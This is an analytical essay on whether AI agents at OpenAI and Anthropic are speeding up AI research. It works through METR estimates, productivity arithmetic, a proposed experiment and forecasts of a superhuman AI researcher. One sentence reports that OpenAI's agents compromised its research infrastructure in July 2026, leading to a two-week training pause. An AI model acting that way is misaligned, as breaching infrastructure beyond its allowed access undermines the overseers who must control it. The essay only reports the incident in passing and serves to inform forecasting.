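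At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher used more than $600 worth of computing power a day for these agents in mid-August, $1,500 in September and $2,400 in October. The heaviest tenth used at least $23,000 a day. OpenAI's own cost is probably lower. By October, agents were doing 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher each day, 11 times as much as in May, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026).

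People still supplied most of the important ideas. Researchers who work on the main training stage said people came up with every core idea behind GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, they said they developed some ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited the agent with key insights. These are only a few people's recollections, but AI contributing important ideas would matter more for an intelligence explosion than another rise in the amount of code.

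### Code, tasks and the pace of progress

The companies' figures don't measure how much AI progress has sped up. Code is the easiest output to count. Anthropic reported that its code output had risen eightfold by the second quarter of 2026, and METR's Thomas Kwa tried to work out what that increase implies about research.

Suppose a researcher used to spend half the working day coding and half on other work, such as planning experiments and interpreting results. If research always needed code and other work in fixed proportions, even instant coding could only double the output, because the other work would still take as long. An eightfold rise in code means that either researchers can partly replace other work with code, for example by trying more ideas instead of thinking longer about each, or much of the extra code isn't very useful.

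Kwa models this with an elasticity of substitution between code and other work. With an elasticity of 0.5, coding must have become about 23 times as fast to produce eight times the code. If researchers divide their time optimally and waste no code, their total output then rises about 2.7-fold. With an elasticity of 1, coding is only eight times as fast and total output rises about 2.8-fold. In both cases, total output rises much less than the amount of code. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with the model's assumptions and conclusion.

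Task success has a similar problem. In an invented example, an agent tries ten tasks that would each take a researcher three hours, and it succeeds at 46% of them. The researcher spends half an hour checking each result and then does the failed tasks by hand. The work takes about 21 hours instead of 30, so the researcher is about 1.4 times as productive. If the agent's failures are hard to notice, checking takes longer and the gain could disappear.

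That gain is only in labour, and AI research also needs compute for experiments. If labour's share of research is one third, as Ho and Whitfill's figures suggest, and the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute is 1, then 1.4 times the labour makes software progress only about 12% faster (the cube root of 1.4 is about 1.12). The true effect may be larger, because agents can also do work that nobody would otherwise have had time for, but the success rate alone isn't enough to tell. OpenAI also warns that part of the rise from 23% to 46% may come from researchers changing which tasks they hand over.

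The same arithmetic applies to the 12-fold productivity that Anthropic's staff reported. The cube root of 12 is about 2.3, so software would improve 2.3 times as fast. If software provides half of all AI progress and compute keeps growing at its usual rate, total progress would be about 1.65 times as fast, close to the 1.7 that METR's estimates imply. The match adds little confidence in either figure, because METR distrusts the polls and the shares of progress from software and compute are uncertain. Still, a very large gain in individual productivity is compatible with a modest gain in the pace of AI progress.

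OpenAI's figures point to a smaller effect. Employees said they would give up 30% of their team's compute, or 40% of its staff, to keep the best coding agents for three months. On the same assumptions, losing that much compute would slow software progress by 21%, and losing that many people would slow it by 16%. Software progress with agents would then be 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast as without them. OpenAI's version of Epoch AI's index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, which is 17% faster than Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. Both comparisons are rough, since the trade was hypothetical and the two index figures cover different periods. Still, the pace of improvement rose far less than agents' working time, which grew 11-fold.

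### Separating automation from compute

AI progress can speed up because AI does more of the research or because the company has more chips. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause at Anthropic. Growth in compute for experiments is harder to rule out. At OpenAI, the number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August 2026 as the use of agents grew, but the company's available compute had also grown a great deal since 2025.

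A company could measure software progress more directly by training a test model every few months with its latest methods and a fixed number of operations. If each new version improved by more than the last, software progress would be accelerating, regardless of how many chips the company had. The test would still not show whether people or AI found the better methods, since having more chips also lets people try more ideas.

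To separate the causes, the company could randomly assign some teams to use last year's AI models for two months, and separately assign some teams less compute. That gives four groups:

| | Usual compute | Half the compute |
|---|---|---|
| **Latest AI models** | Normal work | Shows what compute contributes |
| **Last year's AI models** | Shows what newer AI contributes | Shows whether each can replace the other |

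If teams with older AI found far fewer improvements despite having their usual compute, automation would be the main cause. If halving the compute hurt teams with the latest AI as much as the others, better AI would not be making up for a lack of chips. The experiment would be expensive, and ideas would spread between teams, making the differences look too small.

Accidental interruptions are less informative. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure and paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. In August it placed further restrictions on its Astra model. During the following week, researchers used 59% less computing power for one kind of training on Astra-class models, but they moved about 85% of the freed computing power to other models. Comparing progress before and after would therefore mostly measure a change in what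 the chips were used for.

METR's assessment is still much stronger evidence of a near explosion than any hardware milestone, because it concerns AI speeding up AI research, which defines an explosion. Suppose, with invented figures, that such a finding had a 40% chance of appearing by now if an explosion is near and a 10% chance if it is not. It could appear without a near explosion if AI had doubled the pace as an assistant and then levelled off, or if METR had overestimated the effect. The likelihood ratio of 4 would raise a 10% probability of a near explosion to about 31%. Someone who has already taken into account the algorithms that AI found in 2026 should raise their probability by less.

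### The disagreement over dates

Some leaders of AI companies say the singularity has already begun. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) that humanity was past the event horizon and the takeoff had started. He described scientists' use of AI to speed up AI research as an early form of self-improvement. In his account, hardware contributes later, when robots build more robots, chip factories and data centres. Elon Musk wrote in a one-line post in January 2026 that we had entered the singularity, without giving an argument. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has more cautiously placed us in the foothills of the singularity, and has said that the need for physical hardware may limit how fast AI can improve itself.

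These statements are hard to test, and doubling the pace at one company is far less than an intelligence explosion, in which years of progress would happen in months.

Forecasters who give dates have mostly moved them closer. Lifland and colleagues, some of whom wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, now all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also put the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35–65%. Their biggest reason was METR's assessment. Even in their most aggressive model, made less than three months earlier, the chance that AI would be speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November was below 4%.

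They tried several methods, which gave these dates for the superhuman researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Their full model, restricted to runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent growth in AI's research judgement | July to September 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's automation figures | Late 2027 |
| Extending the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |

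The methods all depend on data from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. If METR's lower figure of 1.3 is right, the first date loses most of its support. None of the methods requires a breakthrough in chips, though they assume that companies can keep running and training AI at a large scale.

Earlier in 2026, Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, from November, Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason for the change was how quickly AI had advanced in mathematics. The argument is based on what AI can do, not on hardware milestones, and is weaker for ideas that take a large training run to test.

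In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam doubts that progress on tests carries over to real work. He points out that the length of tasks OpenAI's agents complete inside the company with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than the *AI 2027* scenario or METR's trend would predict. Real tasks are messier than test tasks and aren't selected for being easy to grade. But four months is a short period, and the mix of tasks was changing. Naam's objection is a good reason to expect automation to take longer than the tests suggest, but it does not explain away faster improvement in the models themselves.

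The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait than Patel. In a debate that Patel published on 27 November, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. Full automation is a broader goal than automating AI research, so the two forecasts differ partly because they predict different things.

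If the two events are treated as roughly the same, Erdil's figures work out to nearly 10 percentage points of probability per year until 2029 and fewer than 3 per year from then until 2040. This fits Shulman's argument that success is most likely while compute is growing fastest. Hardware also matters more if Erdil is right to doubt that software alone could sustain an intelligence explosion, because AI that had automated its own research would still have to wait for more chips and data centres.
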